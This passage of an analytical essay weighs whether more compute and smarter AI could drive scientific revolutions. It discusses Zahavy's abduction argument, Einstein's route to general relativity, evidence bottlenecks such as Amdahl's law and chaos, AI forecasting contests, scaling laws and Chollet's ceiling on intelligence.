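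Wolf's 2025 claim that language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is now out of date. Shalyt and colleagues cite an OpenAI model that has since disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős by combining techniques from two fields of mathematics. Wolf also counts the use of CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, for gene editing as a paradigm shift, but on the three-grade scale it is a new capability and belongs with new results. His argument about incentives is stronger. Developers train assistants to give answers that people approve of, and people will at first disapprove of an idea that overturns a field. He limits his forecast to what happens "if we just continue on current trends", so he is disputing the claim about scaling today's methods.

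### Zahavy's argument from abduction

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, offers a more formal argument. He relies on a distinction by the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who sorted inferences by what they start from and used a bag of beans as his example.

| Inference | What is known | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans come from this bag. | These beans are white. |
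| Induction | These beans come from this bag. They are white. | All the beans in this bag are white. |
| Abduction | All the beans in this bag are white. These beans are white. | These beans come from this bag. |

Only deduction guarantees its conclusion. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising fact, and the explanation may be wrong. The beans, for example, could have come from elsewhere. Zahavy also counts proposing an entirely new rule as abduction, and this is the kind he cares about.

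His argument runs as follows:

- A scientist can reach a theory's axioms, its unproven starting assumptions, only by deduction, induction or abduction.
- Deduction can't supply them, because it needs axioms to start from.
- Induction couldn't have supplied the axioms of general relativity, because Newton's theory already fitted the data almost perfectly.
- Einstein must therefore have used abduction, and he did it by imagining physical experiences.
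- Language models only manipulate symbols and have no such experiences to draw on, so they can't take this step.

The premise about induction depends on how neural networks learn. A training program measures the gap between the network's prediction and the observation, then calculates which direction to change each weight to shrink that gap. This set of directions is called the gradient. When the gap is near zero, so is the gradient, and the network hardly changes. Zahavy argues that a network trained on the observations of Einstein's time would have learned Newton's theory, and that the remaining error would have been too small to move it to a different one.

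### General relativity, 1907 to 1915

Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity covered only observers moving at constant velocity. In 1907, while writing a review of the theory at the request of the physicist Johannes Stark, Einstein wanted to extend the theory to accelerated motion. He then had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity.

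He developed this into the equivalence principle. Suppose a physicist is in a closed box in empty space, and something pulls the box upward with constant acceleration. If the physicist lets go of a hammer and a feather, the floor rises to meet both at once, so they appear to fall together. Someone in a box at rest on the Earth, with the air removed, would see the same thing. Einstein proposed that no experiment inside a small box can tell the two situations apart. In Newton's theory, all bodies fall equally fast only because the mass that resists acceleration happens to equal the mass that gravity acts on. According to Zahavy, experimenters had confirmed this equality to one part in a billion, and under Einstein's principle it is what one should expect.

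A ray of light that crosses the accelerating box looks curved to the physicist inside, so the principle implies that gravity bends light. By 1912 Einstein had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which gravity bends light, slows clocks and alters the speed of light.

That summer Einstein realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and he asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician in Zurich, for help. Grossmann found the Riemann tensor, an array of quantities that describes how a space curves, and derived from it an expression almost identical to the one in the final theory. Any new theory of gravity had to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and unchanging. The two men wrongly concluded that Grossmann's expression failed this test, because they had made a false assumption about what an unchanging field looks like. They dropped the expression, and in 1913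 published a theory with ten complicated equations that had no clear geometrical meaning.

Einstein defended that theory for two years. By the summer of 1915 he knew that it couldn't handle rotation and that it gave the wrong figure for the orbit of Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun moves slowly round from one orbit to the next, and after subtracting the pull of the other planets, astronomers had 43 arcseconds a century left to explain. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree. The 1913 theory gave 18. In November 1915, with the mathematician David Hilbert working on the same problem, Einstein sent the Prussian Academy a paper a week for four weeks. On 18 November he reported that his new equations gave the right figure for Mercury, and on 25 November he presented the final version:

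R_ik − ½ g_ik R = −κ T_ik

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, T_ik describes the matter and energy present, and κ is a constant.

Zahavy finds it plausible that a language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could derive the equations and could find the mistaken assumption by testing which ones to drop. Grossmann had nearly the right expression in 1913, and a reliable check of the Newtonian case might have saved two years. More computation could then have shortened this revolution considerably, even if it could not have started it. Zahavy thinks only human beings could have supplied the assumptions themselves, above all the equivalence principle.

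### How small the error was

The discrepancy of 43 arcseconds per century is tiny. At that rate, Mercury's orbit takes about 8,400 years to turn by one degree, and the discrepancy is roughly one part in 12.5 million of the angle Mercury covers in a century. But astronomers could measure it reliably, and a learner that compares its errors with the precision of the instruments would have noticed it. So the claim of "almost no error" holds for the average over all observations but not for Mercury.

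Zahavy's better point is that simple repairs could remove the error. Astronomers proposed a hidden planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall showed that Newton's theory could also account for the shift if gravity weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. That changes one number in Newton's theory, whereas general relativity replaces the geometry of the universe, so a machine searching for the shortest description would probably have chosen Hall's number. Evidence eventually counted against both repairs, because observers failed to find Vulcan and Hall's exponent did not fit the Moon's motion.

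The premise also fits a program that predicts the motion of planets better than it fits a language model, whose training error comes from predicting text. The physics literature available in 1907 included Ernst Mach's criticisms of Newton's absolute space and many arguments about Mercury's orbit. Training on that literature would push a model to reproduce physicists' doubts, but this doesn't settle whether the model would use them to develop new concepts.

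Abduction is also hard to separate from induction. Inducing a rule from many cases and inventing one to explain a single surprising case both produce a rule, so they differ mainly in how much evidence there is and how familiar the concepts are. Solomonoff's method already covers both, since it can rank theories after a single observation. According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, Zahavy accepts that language models can pick the most plausible explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does with symptoms. He denies only that they can invent a cause for which no verbal template exists. His own example of a test for abductive reasoning is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. *Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports a verified score of 97.5 percent for that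 model on the first version of the test. Zahavy's argument therefore has to rest on verbal templates, but anyone could have written "an observer falling from a roof feels no gravity" in 1900.

### Prediction without theory

Shalyt and colleagues worry about the direction of AI research in physics, which they say repeats the history of physics in reverse. They don't claim that machines lack the creativity to develop new frameworks.

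Human physics began with prediction. Babylonian and Mayan astronomers forecast eclipses from cycles in their records, without equations of motion. Laws such as Kepler's came next, then frameworks such as Newton's and Einstein's. Early AI systems for physics, including BACON, searched for explicit equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for proteins and GraphCast for weather, make excellent predictions but provide no equations. Shalyt and colleagues attribute this to practical incentives and to Sutton's "Bitter Lesson".

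They think it matters for revolutions because, as the philosopher Mario Bunge argued, a theory that only connects inputs with outputs has no internal concepts to question. In Kuhn's account, scientists lose confidence in a theory's concepts, but a network that makes a bad prediction just gets more training. Djajadikerta gives the example of Maxwell's equations, which implied the existence of undetected low-frequency waves that later became the basis for radio. He argues that a system trained on the electromagnetic measurements of the time might have predicted similar measurements perfectly but would never have led anyone to radio.

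This is the weakest of the arguments as an objection to compute, though I think it fairly describes where the money went. A trend in what researchers choose to build is weak evidence of what they could build. Shalyt and colleagues say the reversal isn't a law, and some of their own examples are exceptions, such as the formulas for particle collisions that language models helped to find in 2026. They add that some subjects may have no simple underlying theory, in which case a good predictor is the best anyone can hope for. Their stronger point is that no AI system has yet produced a new framework, which they attribute to a lack of judgement. A few physicists can sense which odd idea is worth years of work, but hardly anyone has written down how they do it, so a model has little to learn that skill from.

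They also suspect that models give up unpopular ideas too easily, because training pulls them toward a field's consensus. Einstein, by contrast, stayed with relativity for a decade. If a model had a 90 percent chance of keeping an unorthodox assumption at each step of an argument, only about one run in 200 would still hold it after 50 steps. That would be a serious handicap if the model ran only once, but a modest one for a company that can afford a thousand runs, provided a person or a program can recognise which of the surviving runs is worth reading.

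### Whether a concept can lie outside a search

The claim that a new concept can't be expressed in the terms a search uses is correct for some searches. BACON could multiply and divide columns of data, and no number of products and ratios will yield a Riemann tensor. The claim is wrong for a search over all computer programs, such as Solomonoff's, and for a language model, which can write any sentence and any program. The only remaining objection to these is that the search would take too long or would fail to identify the new concept among its results.

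The question then becomes how much computation the search would need, and the history gives a rough idea. Einstein found much of what he needed in other people's work, including the tensor that describes matter and energy, which he took from Max von Laue. His own contribution was to treat the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as a clue, to demand that the laws take the same form for all observers, and to connect curvature with energy. Each of these ideas fits in a sentence, so a believer in search will say that a good prior should find them. I would hesitate to agree, because the ideas sound obvious now but seemed unpromising to the physicists of 1907, and the prior would have come from their writings.

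### Contradictions as error signals

A learner with no errors in its data may still find that two of its theories can't both be true. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly over any distance, while in special relativity, no influence travels faster than light. Anyone who accepted both theories in 1907 held contradictory beliefs, regardless of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit.

Zahavy grants that a modern AI could flag this kind of clash much as it flags a bug in a program. Shalyt and colleagues propose to build on this with a system that puts forward temporary axioms, derives their consequences with algebra software, and treats every contradiction as an error to reduce. I think this defeats the premise that there was no signal towards new axioms, because anyone who read both literatures could have found one.

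Zahavy replies that finding the fault is different from finding the repair, and history supports him here. In 1912 and 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published theories of gravity that agreed with special relativity and left space flat. The later version removed the contradiction just as general relativity did, but it wrongly predicted that starlight doesn't bend near the Sun and that Mercury's orbit turns slightly backward. A machine that worked only from contradictions could have stopped at Nordström's theory. To do better, it would have needed either a preference for Einstein's principles or the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the turning of Mercury's orbit. That discrepancy was more useful for choosing between new theories than for showing that a new theory was necessary.

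### Machines that choose their own variables

Programs rely less on people for their variables now than they did in 1992, when Chalmers, French and Hofstadter could fairly criticise them for it. By then, BACON.4 had already invented a property equivalent to mass. Li, Gu and Wu trained a network on the apparent positions of the Sun and Mars, and it arrived at Sun-centred angles that were not in its data. Other researchers have built programs that sort raw pixels into objects and look for rules that the objects follow. These programs develop the description and the theory together, which is close to what the three critics asked for.

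But these programs succeed with very little data only because their designers restrict what counts as an acceptable theory, which is again a kind of help. In each case the new variables made the observations easier to predict or describe, and none of the programs has had to give up variables that already worked. So although the programs are a good answer to the objection to BACON, they don't solve Zahavy's problem.

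### Zahavy's remedy

Zahavy thinks machines could take Einstein's step, but that they would need a world model, meaning a system that simulates a physical environment and predicts how it will change. He doesn't think a video generator is enough, since it shows an apple falling only because unsupported apples fall in most of its training videos. He prefers systems like Google DeepMind's Genie, in which an agent can act on the simulated world. Such an agent could cut the cable of a simulated lift and see what happens inside.

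A world model is a computer program, and training one takes a great deal of compute. So although his title is a flat denial, Zahavy rejects only the claim that scaling language models will produce a new framework. He does not dispute the claim about feasible compute, and he sketches a way it could come true. His argument challenges forecasts of revolutions from larger language models, but a forecaster who expects laboratories to change their methods can agree with nearly all of it.

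It is less clear that the remedy would work. Zahavy himself notes that a predictor can fit its data well and still learn the wrong mechanism. A simulated lift can also show only what its physics contains. If the simulation follows Newton's laws, the agent will see that objects in an accelerating lift fall together, just as they do under gravity, and it could notice the coincidence, as Einstein did. But Einstein proposed that the match between acceleration and gravity also holds for clocks and light, and a Newtonian simulation gives no evidence that clocks run slower near the floor of the lift.

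## The view that evidence, not thinking, sets the pace

In 1907 Einstein predicted that a clock lower in a gravitational field runs slower than one higher up. Robert Pound and Glen Rebka first measured the effect precisely in 1960, by sending gamma rays along a 22-metre tower at Harvard, using a technique that was only two years old. More thinking could not have replaced their measurement, because it is easy to imagine a universe in which the two clocks agree, and someone had to check whether we live in one.

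Some people think researchers are more often short of evidence than of ideas, so a machine that thinks a million times faster will spend most of its time waiting for the next experiment.

### Thinkism

In *Thinkism* (2008), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, gave the name "thinkism" to the opposing belief that one can solve a problem just by thinking about it smartly enough. Kelly was responding to a scenario popular among believers in the Singularity, a predicted moment when self-improving machines make progress too fast for people to follow. In this scenario, a new AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power and works out within hours how artificial proteins fold. It then emails orders to laboratories, and two days later it has the parts of a tiny machine that can build better machines.

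Kelly replied that even the cleverest reader couldn't learn how a cell ages from the existing papers, because they don't contain the answer. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and a faster thinker can't hurry a cell's metabolism. He expected AI to speed science up and to ask questions no human would ask, and objected only to the idea that results would come at once. He overstated the case when he wrote that physicists a thousand times smarter would know nothing new without a collider, since Einstein learned a great deal from measurements that were already old.

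### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei accepts most of Kelly's premises and still expects enormous acceleration. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what such a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would run short of. Economists ask the same about labour and machinery: an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei's list of what might run short, or otherwise hold intelligence back, is as follows:

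- The outside world is slow. Cells and animals live at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- People impose constraints, such as the law on clinical trials, and they are slow to change their habits.
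- Physical laws set limits that no amount of ingenuity removes, such as the speed of light.

Amodei nevertheless predicts that powerful AI would deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years, the forecast Wolf was answering. He estimates that major discoveries, usually tools for measuring or altering living things, come about once a year and together drive more than half of the field's progress. He thinks more intelligence would greatly speed up these discoveries, because the same few people make them repeatedly and they often come years later than they could have. Most of them also don't depend on one another, so many teams could work at once. He is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10 years but very sceptical of a hundred years in one, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

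Amodei's main example of a late discovery is weaker than it looks. Biologists had seen CRISPR sequences in bacteria since the 1980s, and he says it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that the system could edit genes. But experimenters did not show that CRISPR works as an immune system until 2007, and the key demonstration that it can cut chosen DNA followed in 2012. For most of those 25 years, people lacked the facts that would have made gene editing with CRISPR a sensible idea. Scientists who make repeated discoveries are ambiguous evidence too, because one famous result also brings a scientist more money and better students.

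### How much waiting matters

Suppose a project takes ten years, of which three go on waiting for experiments and seven on thinking, writing and planning. If thinking became instantaneous, the project would still take three years, so it would finish only 3.3 times sooner. If the experiments took one year out of ten, infinitely fast thinking would give a speed-up of ten. In general, if experiments take a fraction w of the time and the rest goes k times faster, then

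speed-up = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

Computer scientists know this formula as Amdahl's law.

| Share of time spent on experiments | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Amodei's forecast amounts to a speed-up of about ten times. By the formula, this is possible only if biologists spend at most a tenth of their calendar time waiting for experiments, or if AI also makes the experiments fewer or shorter, as Amodei expects. A tenth seems low for work that involves breeding mice. But the formula applies to a single chain of dependent steps, not a whole field. Given enough laboratories, a million copies of an AI could run thousands of projects in parallel, and biology would then produce far more each year even if no project finished faster than its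 experiments allowed.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of advanced AI, thinks that people badly underestimate how much a strong mind could infer from a little evidence. In his story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code. Over about seven weeks, the world receives 4,194,304 bits, which form a picture of objects in another universe. Another picture arrives every ten years. Physicists work out much of the other universe's physics from a handful of these pictures.

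Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have general relativity "under direct consideration" by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps ranked below Newton's theory. He also answers the objection that finite data can support only so many conclusions. He says the limit is that one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability. This limit is generous, because an uncompressed webcam frame of 640 by 480 pixels, with 24 bits for each pixel, contains about 7.4 million bits, whereas the exposition of general relativity described earlier needs about 49,000.

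But Yudkowsky adds that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. Most of those 7.4 million bits record the colour of an apple. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined what a machine that knew nothing else could and could not learn from the frames.

If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the markings near its centre shift more than those near its edge, which suggests a solid object in three dimensions. A third frame shows acceleration, because at 30 frames a second an apple in free fall drops about 1.1 centimetres further in the second interval than in the first. That difference rules out any law under which unsupported objects hang still or fall at a constant speed. But some constant acceleration will fit any three positions, so checking whether the acceleration is constant requires a fourth frame.

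Even a long video would fit many different laws. The ground might push or pull on everything equally. Objects might carry some invisible charge, or might speed up naturally unless something stops them. The camera might be in a spaceship accelerating upward. titotal points out that Ockham's razor counts against Newton's explanation, which needs an unseen body some 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the video.

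Even if the machine guesses correctly that the apple is falling towards a distant mass, it still has to find out how the force changes with distance. During a two-metre fall, an inverse-square law and an inverse-cube law give positions that differ by about a tenth of a micrometre, far less than a webcam can resolve. The relativistic correction to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface is even smaller, less than one part in a billion. Watching two apples doesn't help either. If each weighs 100 grams and they hang half a metre apart, their mutual attraction moves each one by about a nanometre in ten seconds (titotal's own figure is roughly ten times too small). A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such an attraction in 1798, but he needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

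At the end, titotal reveals that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer animations whose code contains neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. A machine that deduced either theory from those pictures would have been wrong about the animated world they show.

This refutes the strong reading of Yudkowsky's claim, that the machine would give general relativity a high probability. The weak reading, that the theory would merely appear on a list, is not refuted but amounts to little, because Solomonoff's method lists every computable theory before the first frame arrives. Yudkowsky's claim still has some merit, because one of titotal's rival explanations, the accelerating spaceship, is the comparison Einstein started from. But the video could give a machine only the same first clue as Zahavy's simulated lift.

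The story also depends on new evidence more than its moral suggests. Two theories of the first picture remain after years of study by the best minds on Earth. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which arrives ten years later, are enough to rule out one of them.

### Chaos and computational irreducibility

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose that errors in a weather forecast double every two days and that a forecaster can tolerate errors up to a fixed size. Measuring today's weather ten times more accurately allows log₂ 10, or about 3.3, extra doublings before the errors get that large, which extends the forecast by about 6.6 days. A thousandfold improvement extends it by about 20 days. To extend it by a year, the forecaster would have to reduce the initial error by a factor of about 10^55. Extra intelligence might help the forecaster find a better model of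 the atmosphere or decide where to put the instruments, but the forecaster still couldn't recover details of the starting conditions that nobody measured.

The British physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram described a limit that holds even with perfect measurements. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he studied rows of black and white cells that change by simple rules. Under the one he numbered Rule 30, a cell turns black if its left neighbour was black, or if it or its right neighbour was black, but not if both conditions hold. Starting from a single black cell, and with 1 for black, the first rows are

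1
111
11001
1101111

A formula can give the position of a stone dropped in a vacuum after any number of seconds, without working through the seconds in between. Nobody had found such a formula for the middle column of the cellular automaton Rule 30 when Wolfram offered prizes for results about it in 2019. He conjectured that many systems in nature also have no such shortcut, a property he called computational irreducibility. The only way to learn what an irreducible system will do is to watch it or simulate it step by step.

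When there is no shortcut for predicting a system, a superintelligence would have no advantage over a less intelligent machine of the same speed, though a machine twice as fast would get twice as far. Wolfram's conjecture is hard to prove for any particular system, and its practical importance is limited because people seldom need to know the state of every cell. An engineer can predict the pressure in a boiler without tracking individual molecules. Much of science consists of finding quantities, like pressure, that can be predicted with such shortcuts, and intelligence may help a great deal with that.

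### Irreducible error and the forecasting tournaments

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a related idea, irreducible error, to human affairs. Irreducible error is the part of a forecaster's error that remains however good the forecaster is, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Suppose an event has a true probability of 70 percent, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.21, the lowest possible. A decent forecast of 60 percent has an average penalty of 0.22, so perfect judgement would reduce it by only 0.01, and the rest is irreducible.

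Narayanan and Kapoor think that people are already close to this limit in some important areas. On their website, AI Snake Oil, they predicted that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. Politics may be especially hard to forecast because governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas carrying an umbrella, as Lawfare remarks, doesn't stop the rain. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* nonetheless included Narayanan and Kapoor's forecasting prediction among those that events had disproved or soon would.

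The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular contests between bots and a panel of professional forecasters, the Pros. The scores below are from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better.

| Contest | Bots' score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
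| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap is far too small to distinguish from luck. The result is for a team of the ten best bots, and four of the ten Pros still ranked above every individual bot. In February, Metaculus (2026) had projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027.

Other contests gave similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among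 the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares such successes to exhibition results but still concludes that the machines are close to the best humans.

The claim of parity on ForecastBench is open to challenge. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and acknowledges that it has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, from a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects that those forecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally work and update as a team. It adds that the systems may be copying prediction markets, since forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), another pseudonymous author, compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices and found that none of the 527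 forecasters, including the superforecasters, had beaten them after a correction for the number of tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction still held in late 2026, but only barely. The bots had caught up with the best humans but had not clearly passed them, which is consistent with both being close to a ceiling or with the bots being on their way to surpassing humans. A few more seasons should show which is right, because the bots' score should stay near zero if there is a ceiling. Some AI traders have made money betting against market prices, including one developer who turned $35 into $1.94 million, but people tend to hear about the winners, and a return that extreme is partly luck.

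How much error is irreducible also depends on what the forecaster can find out. An election that looks like a coin toss from published polls may be much more predictable to someone with better polls. For one Metaculus question, a bot read Amharic election results in Ethiopian government files, and this extra evidence made some of the error reducible.

The questions in these contests are mostly about what will happen soon. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that nobody has yet shown that the bots do as well at predicting the effects of a policy change, or at forecasting decades ahead. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing the first ability in Freeciv, a strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare the results. They can't do that with a real election. People run experiments largely because reasoning about the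 effects of a change is so unreliable.

### Getting more out of the evidence

People who expect more from intelligence can accept that evidence limits the pace of research and argue that intelligence can loosen that limit, for example by choosing better experiments. Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely explanations for an effect. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500 experiments on average, but one who can design each experiment so that half of the remaining explanations predict one result and half the other will need ten. By Yudkowsky's own limit, nobody can do better than ten with yes-or-no experiments, but few real research programmes come close. If a project spends 30 percent of its time on experiments and AI halves the number it needs, the greatest possible speed-up rises from 3.3 times to 6.7 times.

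*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026) describes laboratory systems that already choose a measurement for what it could reveal, even if it is unlikely to give the best result. In one case, a model learned from a laboratory's records of chemical reactions, including the failures. The conditions it recommended worked 89 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for conditions that experienced people had picked. Researchers can also run experiments in parallel. One group produced about 776,000 measurements of protein folding stability this way.

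A second possibility is to simulate the world and experiment on the simulation. Kelly anticipated this and replied that somebody has to check the simulation against the real world, which can go no faster than the real process. Results since 2008 support both sides. AlphaFold solved much of the protein folding problem, which Kelly had mocked believers in the Singularity for raising, and it now predicts in minutes a structure that once took months to determine in a laboratory. But its developers trained it on structures that experimenters had been collecting since the 1970s. Ding notes that such predictors still do badly on the flexible loops of antibodies, for which there are few measured structures. He adds that one screening study with the latest AlphaFold produced a substantial proportion of false positives.

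The strongest reply is that scientists have already published evidence whose meaning no one has noticed. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, gave an example in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold. One group of papers reported that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. Another reported that fish oil thins the blood and makes platelets less likely to clump. The two groups hardly ever cited each other, and Swanson found no one who had concluded that fish oil might help. He had no medical training and did no experiments. In 1989, a small controlled trial found that fish oil did help patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

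Swanson reasoned that if A affects B in one literature, and B matters for C in another, then A may affect C. The hard part was reading both literatures, a kind of task language models are good at. In 1988 he connected magnesium with migraine in the same way. In a more recent case described by Ding, researchers used machine learning to search about 22,000 old mass spectrometry records for unrecognised reactions, and confirmed some of them in the laboratory.

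Nobody knows how much more of this there is to find. Swanson's finding was a new result on the three-grade scale and used no new concepts. It also stayed a hypothesis until doctors had tried it on patients. And a machine can read only what people wrote down, while Ding points out that researchers often leave out failed experiments and observations they can't explain. These omissions could hinder a conceptual revolution, since they may include Kuhn's anomalies.

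### Fields short of data and fields short of ideas

A rough test of whether evidence limits a field is to ask if a brilliant person with unlimited time could settle its main questions from the existing record. In mathematics they usually could, apart from any computation needed, because a proof requires no laboratory. Medicine has at least some questions that can be answered from the existing record, like those Swanson answered. More thinking should bring quick progress on both kinds of question.

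In research on human ageing, evidence comes slowly. Testing a treatment meant to add decades to life requires either decades of follow-up or a reliable early marker of ageing, and Amodei names the lack of such a marker as perhaps the main obstacle. Antibody design has too few measured structures to work from, and particle physics has long had more theories than data to test them.

In some fields, the limit on progress shifts between evidence and thinking. Physicists before 1900 had enough mathematical skill, but they had no reason to think that energy comes in packets until laboratories in Berlin measured the glow of hot bodies precisely enough to contradict the existing formula. Einstein, by contrast, needed very little new data to develop general relativity. Physicists trying to unite general relativity with quantum physics lack both the ideas and the evidence. They know that the two frameworks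 conflict, but the conditions in which a new theory's predictions would differ clearly from the old ones are far beyond any accelerator. A superintelligence might write down the right theory together with twenty others that fit every measurement ever made. It would then need an experiment that nobody knows how to build, though it might be better than physicists at inventing one.

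## The view that extra intelligence brings shrinking gains

Mathematicians rarely have to wait for experiments, but even they might get less and less from each addition of computing power. People who expect shrinking gains tend to run these claims together:

- Ability grows slowly with compute, so a model trained with ten times as much computation is only slightly more capable.
- Achievement grows slowly with ability, so a much cleverer mind gets only a little more done.
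- Each new idea costs more than the last, because researchers find the easy ones first.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A cleverer machine might be very expensive to build and still worth the money, and ideas could get harder to find even if researchers' ability never changed.

### What ten times the compute buys

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well each predicted the next piece of a text. Their measure, the loss, is lower when the model gives a higher probability to what actually comes next. They found that the loss was roughly proportional to C^−0.05, where C is the training compute, as long as the model's size was well chosen and there was enough data.

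Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 percent. Each further tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent, so halving it takes about a million times the compute. Later versions of the law add a minimum loss, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

These are poor returns, and so far developers have made up for them by spending more. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (Bianchini, Geuna and Shermatov, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute behind leading AI models doubles every five months, or increases tenfold about every 17 months. Spending can't keep up with that pace forever, since it would eventually exceed the whole economy.

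However, a small improvement in each step of a task can make a large difference to the whole. The model in the earlier example had a 90 percent chance of keeping an unorthodox assumption at each step of an argument. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute halves the chance of dropping the assumption.

| Compute | Chance of dropping it at each step | Chance of keeping it for 50 steps | Steps before the chance of keeping it falls to half |
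|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 10 | 5% | 8% | 14 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 53% | 55 |

The gain from each tenfold increase in computation shrinks, from 5 percentage points to 2.5 and then 1.25. But the length of argument the model can manage doubles each time, and its chance of completing a 50-step argument rises from almost zero to slightly better than even. Steady improvement with each tenfold increase can therefore take a model past an important threshold.

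This example assumes a rate of halving that may be far too generous. If the chance of dropping the assumption fell only as fast as Kaplan's loss, each halving would take a million times the compute. Scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and nobody has measured a similar law for the ability to form new concepts. They also hold only for a given method, so a better method could change the exponent.

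### Chollet's ball

François Chollet, the French AI researcher who devised the ARC puzzles, thinks intelligence has a ceiling. He defined intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. In a series of posts in March 2026, which the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet conjectured that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound. He compared raising it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower, and further polishing changes little once a ball is nearly round.

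Chollet granted that even clever people fall somewhat short of the bound. He also expected machines to have advantages such as speed, a larger working memory and perfect recall, but he thought people could get most of these from external tools.

Bounds of this kind certainly exist. In the earlier example, a researcher with 1,024 possible explanations needed at least ten experiments. Becoming cleverer could spare someone who already needs only twelve at most two experiments, but it could spare someone who needs 500 as many as 490. So how close people are to a bound matters much more than whether one exists, and Chollet's posts don't show that people are close.

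The best evidence for this view is how little data people need. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell notes that people score about 85 percent on ARC, which tests the ability to infer rules from a few examples. AI systems did worse when Towell wrote, but Claude Opus 5 has since passed that score. Because scores can't exceed 100 percent, the test also can't measure how far a machine could surpass human efficiency.

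Towell mainly objects that a mind can be close to optimal only for a particular class of problems. People can hold about seven items in mind at once, which suits problems that break down into small parts. In a protein, thousands of components affect one another's positions, and a notebook doesn't help much, because it stores the components without letting anyone consider them all together. AlphaFold could account for many more of these interactions, and it predicted structures that people had been unable to work out for decades.

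Towell also relies on the No Free Lunch theorem, the result that no method beats every other across all possible problems. This adds little, because the theorem averages over problems with no pattern, while scientists work in a world that has many patterns. The protein example is better evidence, although Chollet could count AlphaFold as one of the external tools people have built.

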